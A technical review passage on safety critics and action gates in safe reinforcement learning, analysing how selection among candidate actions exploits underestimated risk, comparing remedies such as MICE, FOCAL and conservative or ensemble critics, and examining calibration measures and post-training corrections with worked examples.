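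The agent's preference for reward has a similar effect when some candidates are safe. Suppose 8 of 16 candidates are safe, and the gate admits all 8 along with an average of 5% of the unsafe ones. An agent that picks at random among the admitted actions takes an unsafe one about 4% of the time. Now suppose the unsafe actions earn more, as a shortcut past a hazard often does. An agent that picks the admitted action with the highest reward then takes an unsafe one whenever the gate admits any, which happens 34% of the time.

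Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk also favours actions whose risk is underestimated. Suppose 16 actions all have a true risk of 10%, and the estimator adds an independent normal error to each, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of three percentage points. The lowest of the 16 estimates is on average 1.77 standard deviations, or 5.3 points, too low. The chosen action therefore has an average estimated risk of 4.7% and will often pass a 5% threshold. The average gap grows with the number of actions, from 0.56 standard deviations with two to 2.51 with 100.

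The gap is smaller if one action is clearly safer than the rest, because that action will usually have the lowest score despite the errors. The gap also shrinks if the errors are correlated, as they tend to be for similar actions scored by the same network. A correlation of 0.75 halves the gap to 0.88 standard deviations. The shared part of the error moves all 16 estimates together, so comparing them can't reveal it.

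Training searches much more widely than a gate with 16 candidates. Over thousands of updates, it shifts the policy towards actions with lower estimated risk, even when their true risk is no lower. If an error persists, the policy can learn to exploit it in every episode. Selecting for low estimates can therefore make random errors behave like the adversarial ones that Einbinder and colleagues simulated. Testing the gate on randomly chosen actions understates its error rate in use, which conformal policy control tries to correct.

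### How the recursion passes the bias back

A critic that learns recursively can build this bias into its own training targets. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, start from an update that assumes the agent will take the action with the lowest estimated cost in the next state. If each estimate contains an error ε with a mean of zero, then

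E[min over a′ of (Q(s′, a′) + ε)] ≤ min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The target is too low on average, and the estimate for the earlier state inherits this error. The update for the state before that takes another minimum and lowers the estimate again. If each minimum is too low by b, the total bias approaches

γb / (1 − γ)

With a discount of 0.99, this is 99 times b. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.001 and every state offers 16 equally risky actions. Then b is 0.00177, and the bias reaches about 0.07 after 50 steps of recursion and 0.175 in the limit. An action with a true score of 0.20 could end up with an estimated score of 0.025. Taking a minimum at every step tends to give the errors the same sign, which is the worst case used to derive the earlier limit of r/(1 − γ).

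Many safety critics evaluate the current policy and never take an explicit minimum. The bias can still arise if the policy trains to lower the critic's score. Gao and colleagues adapt an argument from earlier work on reward estimates. Let π be the policy after a small update that uses the true cost Q*, and π̂ the policy after an update of the same size that uses the estimate Q̂. On average,

Q̂(π̂) ≤ Q̂(π) ≤ Q*(π) ≤ Q*(π̂)

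The first inequality holds because π̂ minimises the estimate, and the last because π minimises the true cost. The middle one is an assumption that the estimate for π does not exceed its true cost. Together they imply that the estimate for the learned policy is at or below its true cost. A critic that starts out pessimistic enough breaks the middle inequality, which is why pessimism is used as a remedy.

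Another remedy is to choose an action with one estimator and check it with a second. If their errors are independent, the second accepts an unsafe choice 5% of the time, however many candidates the first compared. In the state with 16 unsafe candidates, this cuts the chance of accepting an unsafe action from 56% to 2.8%. The protection weakens if the program tries the next candidate after each refusal, because it then selects for the second estimator's errors too.

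Double Q-learning applies this idea during training by keeping two value functions. Gao and colleagues note that it works less well when a separate policy network chooses the actions. Such a policy changes slowly, so the two value functions stay similar and share much of their error.

### Underestimated costs during training

Gao and colleagues looked for this bias in two standard algorithms. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) keeps each new policy close to the last and uses the estimated cost to predict whether the new policy will stay within the cost limit. PID Lagrangian adjusts the weight of a cost penalty according to how far the cost exceeds its limit. For various states, Gao and colleagues compared the estimated cost with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. Both algorithms consistently and significantly underestimated the cost across the environments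 tested.

The comparison shows that the estimates were too low, but not why. Standard versions of both algorithms fit the cost estimate to data from the current policy, without an explicit minimum over actions. A critic whose estimates start near zero would also underestimate a high true cost early in training, even if the policy didn't exploit its errors.

Their remedy, MICE, adds an extra cost near remembered violations. It stores unsafe states visited by the previous policy and compresses each one into a shorter list of numbers. For a new state, it finds the ten closest stored states and computes

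extra cost = √(sum of ξ / (distance² + ξ)), with ξ = 0.001

An identical stored state adds 1 to the sum, one at a distance of 0.03 adds about a half, and one at a distance of 1 adds 0.001, so the extra cost falls quickly with distance. MICE normalises this extra cost and multiplies it by a weight β before adding it to the real cost. It raises the weight when the critic underestimates the cost and lowers it when the critic overestimates. Because the true cost is unknown, MICE estimates the direction of the error from costs observed in sampled episodes.

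The weight also shrinks over time because MICE multiplies it by γⁿ at the nth update. With a discount of 0.99, these factors alone would reduce the weight to about 1% of its initial value within 30 updates. The proof that the estimates converge to the true optimal costs relies on this decay. It also assumes a finite problem, a separate table entry for every state-action pair, and unlimited visits to each pair, so it does not cover the neural networks used in the experiments.

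Gao and colleagues trained MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with speed limits, with six runs of ten million steps per method. They compared it with methods including PID Lagrangian and two designed for zero violations, Saute and Simmer. Here "zero violations" means that the average cost stays below a limit of 25, so individual unsafe steps are allowed. On the navigation tasks, MICE exceeded the cost limit much less than the other methods, with a similar or higher return. On the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training, as Saute and Simmer did, and had a higher return than they did. PID Lagrangian had a higher return than MICE on one running task, but exceeded the limit. MICE's cost estimates were also closer to the true values, which were measured by averaging over 1,000 fresh episodes.

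An ablation of MICE replaced the extra cost based on remembered violations with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. The return fell, and violations were more frequent with a constant of 5 than with 3. Adding the same amount to every estimate makes a gate stricter but doesn't change the ranking of the actions, so the most underestimated actions keep their advantage. MICE's extra cost does change the ranking, but only near violations the agent has already experienced.

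### Errors that an average cost can hide

FOCAL, a method for learning from recorded data, selects among candidates in both of the ways described above. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trains a conditional variational autoencoder to generate actions like those in the data. At each step the autoencoder generates several candidate actions, 16 in one set of experiments. A reachability critic rejects those with a predicted peak harm above zero, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. If the critic rejects every candidate, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted harm.

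Keswani and colleagues point out that if the critic were exact and the network sometimes proposed a safe action, the gate would almost certainly find one given enough candidates. The table below shows how an imperfect critic changes this, by giving the chance that the agent takes an unsafe action. In this example, 20% of the candidates are safe, the unsafe ones earn more reward, and the critic admits every safe candidate.

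| Candidates | Exact critic | Critic that admits 5% of unsafe candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 41% | 48% |
| 8 | 17% | 39% |
| 16 | 3% | 49% |
| 64 | Almost 0% | 93% |

The first few candidates help because one of them may be safe. Beyond about eight, each extra candidate mainly adds another chance that the critic will admit an unsafe action. The best number depends on the false admission rate and on how often the network proposes a safe action, so a designer can't assume that more candidates are safer. The calculation again assumes independent errors, and correlated errors would slow the rise in the last column.

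FOCAL reduces selection bias in its critic in two ways. It trains two reachability critics and uses the higher estimate. For the value of the next state, it fits a value close to the lowest estimated harm among the recorded actions, rather than taking a minimum over all possible actions, many of which are absent from the data. The fit uses a squared loss that penalises a value above an action's estimated harm more heavily than one below it. The fitted value is somewhat pessimistic. If half the recorded actions in a state have a harm of −1 (safe) and half have 25 (a violation), and the loss weights the two kinds of error 9 to 1, the fitted value is 1.6. FOCAL would label this state infeasible even though half its recorded actions are safe.

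Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL on 26 simulated tasks, with three training runs per task and 20 test episodes per run. The table compares FOCAL with FISOR, the earlier method that also learns a reachability critic from recordings. Costs are normalised so that the limit is 1.

| Group of tasks | Reward, FISOR | Reward, FOCAL | Cost, FISOR | Cost, FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
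| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| MetaDrive, simulated driving (9 tasks) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

FOCAL's average cost was within the limit on every task, but Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that its critic classifies some unsafe actions as feasible when the agent chooses an action, and that the method gives no guarantee for individual states. A policy can take unsafe actions and still meet the benchmark's limit because the limit applies to the average cost per episode. It is 10 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 for the others. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1 and a policy faces 40 unsafe choices in an episode. A critic that wrongly classifies 20% of them as feasible allows 8 unsafe steps. With a limit of 10, the normalised cost is 0.8, which counts as safe.

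Averaging over training runs can also hide failures. On one of the tasks where a car drives to a series of goals, FOCAL's normalised cost was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across the three runs. Since costs can't be negative, this average and spread are possible only if one of the three trained policies had a cost of about 1.9, almost twice the permitted amount.

The way a policy learns from a critic also affects how much damage the critic's errors do. FISOR and several other methods use advantage-weighted regression, which trains the policy to imitate recorded actions and gives each one the weight

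exp(A/τ)

where A is the estimated advantage, meaning how much the action's value exceeds the average for its state, and τ is a setting that controls how strongly the weights differ. If the error in A is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ, the average weight is 1.65 times too large. With a standard deviation of 2τ, it is 7.4 times too large. Overestimates raise the weight by more than underestimates lower it, so the policy imitates overrated actions too strongly. Doubling the error in this way also multiplies the variance of the update by more than 600.

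FOCAL instead moves each action a short way in the direction given by the critic's slope, while a second term pulls it back towards the recorded action. It uses the reward critic in states classified as feasible and the reachability critic in the others. Keswani and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance of this update that grows only with the square of the critic's error. The comparison is somewhat biased towards FOCAL, because practical versions of advantage-weighted regression cap the weights, which limits the variance. However, the capped method cannot distinguish between actions whose weights reach the cap.

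When a capped version of advantage-weighted regression replaced FOCAL's update on two tasks, with everything else unchanged, the cost varied more during training and exceeded the limit at several points. With FOCAL's own update, the cost stayed below the limit. However, FOCAL's update can move to unrecorded actions, where the critic may be wrong, whereas advantage-weighted regression only reweights recorded ones. The proof limits how far each training target can move, but a step towards higher reward can still raise the target's estimated harm above zero.

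FOCAL also varies how widely it samples candidate actions, sampling broadly when the critic predicts no violation and staying close to typical recorded actions near the boundary. On one car-driving task, three fixed settings gave costs between 1.36 and 1.63, while the variable setting gave 0.80 with almost the same return. On a drone task, narrowing the fixed setting raised the cost from 0.80 to 1.33, so staying close to the typical action is not always safer.

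### Pessimism about the policy's own actions

One way to oppose selection is to raise the estimated risk of the actions that the policy favours. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, introduced a critic of this kind. Its training loss is

α · (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the policy's actions) + ½ · average of (Q − target)²

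The second part is the usual squared error of a safety critic. The first part is smallest when the policy's actions have high scores and recorded actions have low ones, and α sets how much this matters. If the critic can choose each score separately, the loss is lowest at

Q(s, a) = target + α · (π(a|s) / p(a|s) − 1)

where π is the policy's probability of the action and p is its share of the recorded data for that state.

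Suppose α is 0.05 and the data for a state contain action A 80% of the time and action B 20%, while the policy now chooses B 80% of the time. B's score rises by 0.15 and A's falls by almost 0.04. If A's target is 0.08, its score is then just over 0.04, which is low enough to pass a threshold of 0.05. The critic is pessimistic on average over the policy's actions, but it can understate the risk of an individual action. This term has no effect if the policy chooses each action as often as it appears in the data.

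The method also keeps raising the estimated risk of refused actions during training, because the policy still proposes them and there are no recorded outcomes to hold the estimates down. This should help prevent the critic from underestimating dangers it learned earlier, but it can also make a needless refusal permanent.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the failure probability after each policy update. With high probability, the failure probability is at most

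χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here χ is the permitted failure probability and ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate. Δ is the critic's average overestimate, δ limits how much the policy can change in one update, and ε is the largest average change in risk that switching to the new policy's actions causes in any state. The last term grows with the size of the update, and the overestimate has to offset it.

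With a discount of 0.99, a δ of 0.01 and an ε of 0.01, the last term is 14, which is useless as a limit on a probability. The critic would have to overestimate by about 0.14 to cancel it, which is nearly five times the 3% failure limit used in the experiments. The designer also can't know ε before the update. The only value certain to be large enough is 2, which would require an overestimate of 28, but the paper caps the critic's scores at 1. The guarantee therefore requires far smaller updates or a much better limit on ε.

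The proof also assumes that every executed action passes the gate, whose threshold is

(1 − γ) · (χ − measured failure rate)

If the permitted failure probability is 3% and the measured rate is 1%, the threshold is 0.0002 at a discount of 0.99. If the agent fails more often than permitted, the threshold is negative. In practice the program samples up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest score, even if none passes, in which case the proof's assumption fails. Choosing the lowest of 100 estimates also brings back the minimisation bias of up to 2.5 standard deviations, which the added pessimism has to outweigh.

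Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, including pushing an upright block without toppling it and making a four-legged robot walk without falling. They report up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with comparable or better reward. A stricter limit led to fewer failures but slower gains in reward. Failures still occurred with the limit set to zero, especially early in training, when the critic had large errors. A critic made pessimistic in this way can't identify a danger that the agent has never met, and they note that an agent has to fail a few times before the critic can learn what failure is.

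### Taking the highest of several estimates

Another form of pessimism is to train several critics and use the highest score for each action. An action then gets a low score only if every critic gives it one. The next table shows the effect on the example with 16 equally risky actions, assuming every critic has independent errors. The figures are average errors, in standard deviations of a single critic's error.

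| Critics | Any one action, before selection | Lowest-scoring of 16 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.77 |
| 2 | +0.56 | −0.85 |
| 5 | +1.16 | +0.06 |

With two critics, as in FOCAL, about half of the bias remains. Five critics remove nearly all of it in this example, but they overstate the risk of the average action by more than one standard deviation. If that standard deviation is three percentage points, an action with a true risk of 2% scores 5.5% on average, and a gate with a 5% threshold will usually refuse it. The designer would also need more critics for 100 candidates than for 16, and training a policy in effect compares far more than 100 actions.

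Taking the highest score from an ensemble of critics doesn't correct a mistake that all the critics share. Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their method with an ensemble-based safety critic. The ensemble critic also brought failures close to zero eventually, but it took longer, and their method earned comparable or better reward.

Using only the highest score makes the gate depend on its most pessimistic critic. Averaging the few most pessimistic scores is less extreme. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses a measure of this kind, called conditional value at risk, to combine critics that predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay up over the next several steps. The method reduced catastrophic failures under random disturbances and changes of terrain, and its returns remained competitive.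 It also trains the critics to give smooth predictions and uses a filter that corrects risky actions, so the improvement can't be credited to the ensemble alone.

### Pessimism only where the critic is uncertain

Too much pessimism can harm learning even if it doesn't change the ranking of actions. A policy often learns from the critic's slope, which is how the score changes as the action changes. If most scores are near the maximum, the slope is close to zero and gives the policy little guidance.

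In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) try to apply pessimism only where it is needed. Their method estimates how unfamiliar a recorded state-action pair is from how strongly it could change the critic's weights. The strength of the pessimism term grows with the logarithm of this estimate and doubles if the predicted cost is above the training batch's average. After each update, the method also trains the critic on the most uncertain examples, using costs interpolated from similar examples that the critic predicts with confidence. Like other labels taken from neighbouring examples, these costs can be wrong near the boundary.

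The sign of the pessimism term is puzzling, because minimising the loss as printed raises the estimated cost of the recorded action and lowers that of randomly chosen ones. The conservative critic from 2020 instead lowers the estimate for recorded actions. The printed version would make unfamiliar actions look safer, so anyone using the method should check the code before relying on the formula.

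Bethell and colleagues measured the errors of three safety critics on one navigation task where they could compute the true costs. The mean squared error in the slope was 0.58 for an ordinary critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for theirs. But the conservative critic best reproduced the difference in cost between safe and unsafe areas, with an error of 0.04, compared with 0.09 and 0.08 for the other two.

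The results for trained policies are less clear-cut. Each pair of figures below gives the average reward followed by the average cost per episode.

| Task | Cost limit | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-weighted critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car to goal, easier | 1.0 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| Car to goal, harder | 5.0 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
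| Car pressing buttons, easier | 5.0 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| Car pressing buttons, harder | 5.0 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| Robot arm reaching | 5.0 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| Running with a speed limit | 0.1 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Bethell and colleagues' average results only partly support their conclusion that conservative critics lower costs further than ordinary ones but often reduce performance. The conservative critic had a lower cost than the ordinary one on only two of the six tasks, and a higher reward on four. It clearly lost reward only on the reaching task. Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation in the results.

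The uncertainty-weighted critic earned the highest reward of the three on four tasks, but its average cost was within the limit on only two, the easier goal task and the reaching task. Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer violations than an agent with no safety critic, whose cost on the easier button task was 9.50. Removing the interpolation step raised the average cost on all six tasks, including from 6.32 to 8.02 on the harder button task.

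## Does good calibration prevent breaches?

Pessimism deliberately overestimates risk, whereas calibration aims for estimates that match observed frequencies, so that 5% of the actions with a score of 5% lead to a violation. The gate's threshold could then be read as a probability of violation, which isn't possible with many critics. *EigenSafe* (2025) notes that reachability critics and similar methods typically learn values that don't correspond to the probability of staying safe, and argues that a calibrated critic would allow less needless caution. But calibration is a property of averages, and a gate that uses a well-calibrated estimator can still let most unsafe actions through.

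### Measures of calibration

Let p be the estimated risk of an action, and let y be 1 if a violation followed and 0 if not. An estimator is perfectly calibrated if, for every p,

P(y = 1 | estimate = p) = p

Scores are continuous, so a test set rarely contains the same score twice, and researchers group the test actions into bins of similar scores. For each bin b, let n_b be the number of actions, p_b their average score and f_b the share that ended in a violation. A reliability diagram plots f_b against p_b. If the estimator is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means the estimator understates the risk in that bin.

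Two common measures summarise the diagram in one number. With n test actions in total, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by bin size, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |f_b − p_b|

MCE = max over b of |f_b − p_b|

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies both measures to a classifier's confidence in its answer and recommends the maximum for high-risk applications.

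The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between score and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) · Σ (p − y)²

For a group of actions with the same score p and a true violation rate f, the expected Brier score is f(1 − f) + (p − f)². The second term is the squared calibration error. The first is small when the estimator sorts actions into groups that almost always or almost never lead to a violation. A low Brier score can therefore reflect good sorting, good calibration or a low violation rate.

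### A low average error can hide danger

Suppose 98% of a policy's actions have a predicted and true risk of 0.1%. The other 2% have a predicted risk of 1% and a true risk of 30%. The expected calibration error is

0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.29 = 0.0058

or about 0.6 percentage points, which most papers would count as excellent. A gate with a 5% threshold admits every action. Violations then occur at 0.7% of steps, about six times the predicted 0.12%. Over 200 independent steps, the chance of a breach is 75%, and the scores imply 21%.

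The maximum calibration error shows the full 29-point gap only if the bins are narrow enough to isolate the dangerous group. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, so the first bin runs from 0 to 6.7%. Both groups fall into it, and the maximum error is also 0.6 points. With 15 bins that each hold the same number of actions, the riskiest bin mixes the dangerous 2% with some of the safe actions and shows a gap of about 9 points.

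The Brier score is no more helpful. It is 0.0069 here, compared with 0.0070 for an estimator that assigns every action zero risk and 0.0052 for one that outputs the exact risks. All three scores are small because violations are rare.

According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots whose models turn images and instructions into actions, minimising the expected calibration error ensures that a robot's confidence matches its true chance of success. The survey treats calibration as the trigger for halting the robot. In the example, a robot with an error of 0.6 points would never halt.

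### Calibration is not ranking

A perfectly calibrated estimator can still fail to distinguish unsafe actions from safe ones. If 2% of actions are unsafe and the estimator scores every action at 2%, its calibration error is zero, but a gate with a 5% threshold admits every unsafe action. A second estimator might score each unsafe action at 4% and each safe one at 0.1%. Its calibration error is about 2 percentage points, but a 1% threshold correctly separates all the unsafe actions from the safe ones.

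The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe action scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as half. The constant estimator has an AUROC of 0.5, and the other estimator has an AUROC of 1.

If the estimator is perfectly calibrated and the gate admits only actions with scores up to 5%, then at most 5% of the admitted actions lead to a violation, because their violation rate equals their average score. This bound applies to the mix of actions on which the designer measured calibration, but it may not hold for a particular kind of action.

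For example, suppose the estimator gives a score of 3% to actions on a bridge, where the true risk is 12%, and to actions on flat ground, where it is 2%. If a tenth of the actions take place on the bridge, the average risk is 3% and the score is calibrated. If a new policy takes half its actions on the bridge, the average risk rises to 7% while the score stays at 3%.

Selection among candidates can also make a calibrated estimator miscalibrated on the actions that are executed. Suppose half of all states are icy, where every action has an 8% risk of violation, and the rest are dry, where no action has any. The estimator independently scores each action at 2% with probability 1/4 on ice and 3/4 on dry ground, and at 6% otherwise. Both scores are perfectly calibrated. But if the program samples 16 candidates and executes one that scores below 5%, it finds such a candidate in 99% of icy states.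 The executed actions all score 2%, but about 4% of them end in a violation.

Designers should therefore measure calibration where the gate uses it: near the threshold, among the actions that the agent executes, and separately for different regions of the state space. The simplest check is to add up the scores of all admitted actions and compare the total with the number of breaches. In the hidden-danger example, the scores predict about 12 breaches in 10,000 steps, but about 70 occur.

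Finding the source of the discrepancy takes more data. If 200 actions have scores between 4% and 6%, and 10 of them end in a violation, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.4% to 9.0%. Splitting the actions by terrain widens the interval further. The operator has no outcomes to check for actions with scores above the threshold.

### Correcting the scores after training

Guo and colleagues found that modern image classifiers were often overconfident, with calibration errors typically between 4% and 10%. They explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the cross-entropy loss by making its predictions more extreme. A violation estimator with the same problem would push the scores of risky actions towards zero if those actions happened to end safely in the training data.

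The usual way to correct miscalibration is to fit a function that adjusts the network's scores, without changing the network itself. The function is fitted to a calibration set, which is labelled data kept out of training. Three such functions are common, and they act on either the score p or its log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts back to a probability.

- Temperature scaling outputs σ(z/T). A temperature T above 1 pulls every score towards 50%.
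- Platt scaling outputs σ(az + b), so it can also shift all the scores up or down.
- Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the steps that minimise the squared error.

On a 110-layer image classifier, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling the most effective method on their image tasks. It suits networks that are overconfident in the same way on all inputs, but the estimator in the hidden-danger example is not. The table shows how each method affects that estimator, given unlimited calibration data.

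| Correction | Score of the safe 98% (true risk 0.1%) | Score of the dangerous 2% (true risk 30%) | Does a 5% gate refuse the dangerous 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1% | No |
| Temperature scaling | 0.5% | 2.8% | No |
| Platt scaling | 0.1% | 30% | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1% | 30% | Yes |

With the best single temperature, about 1.3, the estimator overstates the safe group's risk and still badly understates the dangerous group's. When both groups share one bin, these errors partly cancel, and the measured calibration error falls from 0.6 to 0.2 points. When each group has its own bin, the measured error rises to 0.9 points.

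Platt scaling and isotonic regression succeed because the estimator already ranked the dangerous group higher. Suppose f is a strictly increasing correction and the gate's threshold is t. Then

f(p) ≤ t exactly when p ≤ f⁻¹(t)

The corrected gate therefore makes the same decisions as the original estimator with the threshold f⁻¹(t). In the example, applying a 5% threshold after Platt scaling is equivalent to applying a 0.45% threshold to the original scores. A designer could have obtained the same gate by lowering the threshold, but the calibration data showed how far to lower it.

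The correction can't fix errors in how the estimator ranks actions by risk. If the estimator had given both groups a score of 0.1%, every method that uses only the score would raise both to 0.7%. The calibration error would fall to zero, but a 5% gate would admit the same actions and the same breaches would occur. Isotonic regression can give two different scores the same value, but it can't reverse their order. To change the order, the designer needs more information, such as the terrain type, and enough violations on each type to fit a separate correction.

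*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling leaves a classifier's accuracy unchanged. With two classes, this is because scaling never moves a score across 50%. It can, however, move a score across a gate's threshold of 5%. At a temperature of 2, a score of 1% becomes 9%, so the gate blocks an action it previously allowed. A safety critic then needs new outcomes collected with the corrected gate in place, as it would after any change of threshold.

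### Predicting safety from camera images

Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, tested these corrections on networks that take only images as input. The networks predicted, a given number of steps ahead, whether a simulated racing car would be on the track or whether a pole balanced on a cart would be within six degrees of upright. The label describes a single future moment, so a car that left the track and returned before that moment would count as safe.

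They held out three sets of 60,000 examples for the car and three of 90,000 for the pole, far more than most robotics projects have. They used one set to fit the corrections, one to bound the remaining error and one for testing. They tried seven correction methods and kept the one with the lowest calibration error, which for the car was isotonic regression. For one network that predicted 100 steps ahead, the correction reduced the error from 0.116 to 0.012.

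These errors apply to an artificial mix of cases, because Mao and colleagues resampled the training and test data until half the cases were unsafe. If only 2% of cases are unsafe in use, a calibrated score of 5% on the balanced data corresponds to a true risk of about 0.11%, so a gate that kept its 5% threshold would be much too cautious.

They also used a conformal method, which uses held-out data to bound the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in groups of similar cases. The bounds held for 98% of the car's test groups and 96% of the pole's, above the 95% target, but they averaged 9.2 percentage points for the car and 4.1 for the pole. If a designer subtracted the car's average bound from a 5% limit, the gate would admit nothing. The bounds vary between groups and could be tighter where the risk is low.

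A later study, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025), shows that calibration error indicates little about ranking. It reports both for the racing car, and the table gives the results for one of its networks.

| Steps ahead | Calibration error before correction | After correction | Unsafe cases that the network labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.072 | 0.008 | 27% |
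| 120 | 0.135 | 0.009 | 39% |
| 180 | 0.139 | 0.009 | 54% |

The corrected error stays below 0.01 while the share of missed unsafe cases doubles. Images provide less information about events further ahead, so a calibrated network can give more cases a middling score. A stricter cut-off would catch more of the unsafe cases but also reject more safe ones.

The Brier scores from this study should be treated with caution because they conflict with its accuracy figures. One network has a corrected score of 0.002. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, and each prediction on the wrong side of 50% has a squared error of at least 0.25, so at most 0.8% of cases can be mislabelled. The reported accuracy figures for the same network imply that it mislabelled at least 13%.

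Calibration also depends on the images. A network that judges safety from a single image mistook 0.4% of unsafe images for safe ones on ordinary pictures of the car, and 53% on distorted pictures generated by a forecasting model. Mao and colleagues reduced the 53% to 7% by adjusting the network to each picture without using labels. The adjustment rewards confident predictions, which could make the network overconfident, and they do not report the calibration error after the adjustment.

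### Calibrating a collision predictor during training

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a robotics company's system that combines several methods. A learned model predicts the outcome of each candidate action sequence over the next two seconds, and a second network converts the prediction into a collision probability. Temperature scaling corrects this probability. The system also measures how much several predictions disagree on each candidate and penalizes that disagreement. A conformal step sets the rejection threshold.

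Zhong and colleagues also added a penalty for poor calibration to the training loss. They compared two versions of the network on simulated robot-arm tasks, averaging over three training runs.

| | Without calibration loss | With calibration loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Collisions missed | 16% | 14% |

The extra term reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.5, but the network ranked actions almost as well without it. Missed collisions fell by no more than the variation between runs.

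In a test on 1,000 examples from one run, 114 of them collisions, temperature scaling alone lowered the calibration error from 0.072 to 0.052. With 15 bins of about 67 examples each, even a perfectly calibrated network of this accuracy would show an error of roughly 0.02 by chance, so small differences mean little at this sample size.

The miss rates are hard to interpret. Zhong and colleagues state that they set each threshold on validation data to catch 90% of collisions. A detector that scores at random would therefore miss about 10% on new data, but they report that the random detector missed 88%. They explain that they chose and tested the threshold on separate data, but this can't account for such a large difference.

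In use, the system relies for safety on a shield with no learned parts rather than on the learned probability. The shield checks each candidate action for collisions, joint limits and stopping distance, and can veto it whatever its score. Over 600 simulated episodes per version, 18% had a collision with neither protection, 9% with learned ranking alone, 4% with the shield alone and 3% with both. The difference between the last two is about six episodes and could be chance. Removing the calibration loss lowered task success by 2 points, which is also within the noise. Zhong and colleagues do not report the collision rate for that version, so the experiment doesn't show whether better calibration prevented any breaches.

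### Two thresholds from 100 rollouts

*SEVI*, the recovery system for physical robots, set its risk and uncertainty thresholds before online training, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs, and then kept them fixed. The risk thresholds were 0.44 for pulling a block from a stack, 0.61 for placing a nut on a peg and 0.65 for inserting a USB connector. These thresholds separate successful runs from failed ones and do not specify what probability of failure is acceptable.

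The developers measured calibration on the physical USB task and separately tested how well the critic detected unsafe runs. They repeated both tests with distracting objects and different cable layouts.

| Conditions | Expected calibration error | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.07 | 18% | 14% |
| Changed | 0.09 | 43% | 9% |

The calibration error barely changed, but the critic missed more than twice as many unsafe runs, so a designer who monitored only the calibration error would have had little warning.

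The uncertainty threshold contributed more to safety than the new risk score did. During training on the USB task, an average of 35 unsafe events occurred with an earlier type of critic, and 32 with *SEVI* when its gate used only the estimated risk. Adding the uncertainty threshold, so that the gate also rejected actions with high uncertainty, reduced the number to 15. It also reduced unsafe events from 234 to 154 on the block task and from 360 to 310 on the nut task.

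To test how much the exact thresholds mattered, the developers changed both by 20% in each direction. The success rate changed by less than 8% on the block task, 9% on the nut task and 5% on the USB task. The developers do not report the effect on unsafe events, which could change a lot even if the success rate barely does.

A sample of 50 failures can reveal a badly placed threshold but is too small to confirm a low false admission rate. By the binomial formula, a gate that catches all 50 of 50 fresh failures could still miss up to 5.8% in use. If it misses 9 of the 50, its true miss rate could be from 9% to 31%. The sample also can't show whether a score of 0.65 means a 65% risk in use, because the developers fixed the share of failures at half. Checking each kind of failure separately gives even weaker evidence. On the nut task, the robot can fail while grasping, carrying or inserting.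 If the 50 failures were split evenly, each phase would have about 17, and a gate that caught all 17 in one phase could still miss up to 16% of that phase's failures in use.

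## What can conformal methods guarantee on data like the calibration set?

*SEVI* chose thresholds that separated 50 successful runs from 50 failed ones, but did not limit the share of failures they could miss. In conformal prediction, the designer first chooses an acceptable error rate, then uses a calibration set to find a threshold that keeps errors within that rate. The guarantee holds for any estimator, even a poor one, provided that the cases met in use come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

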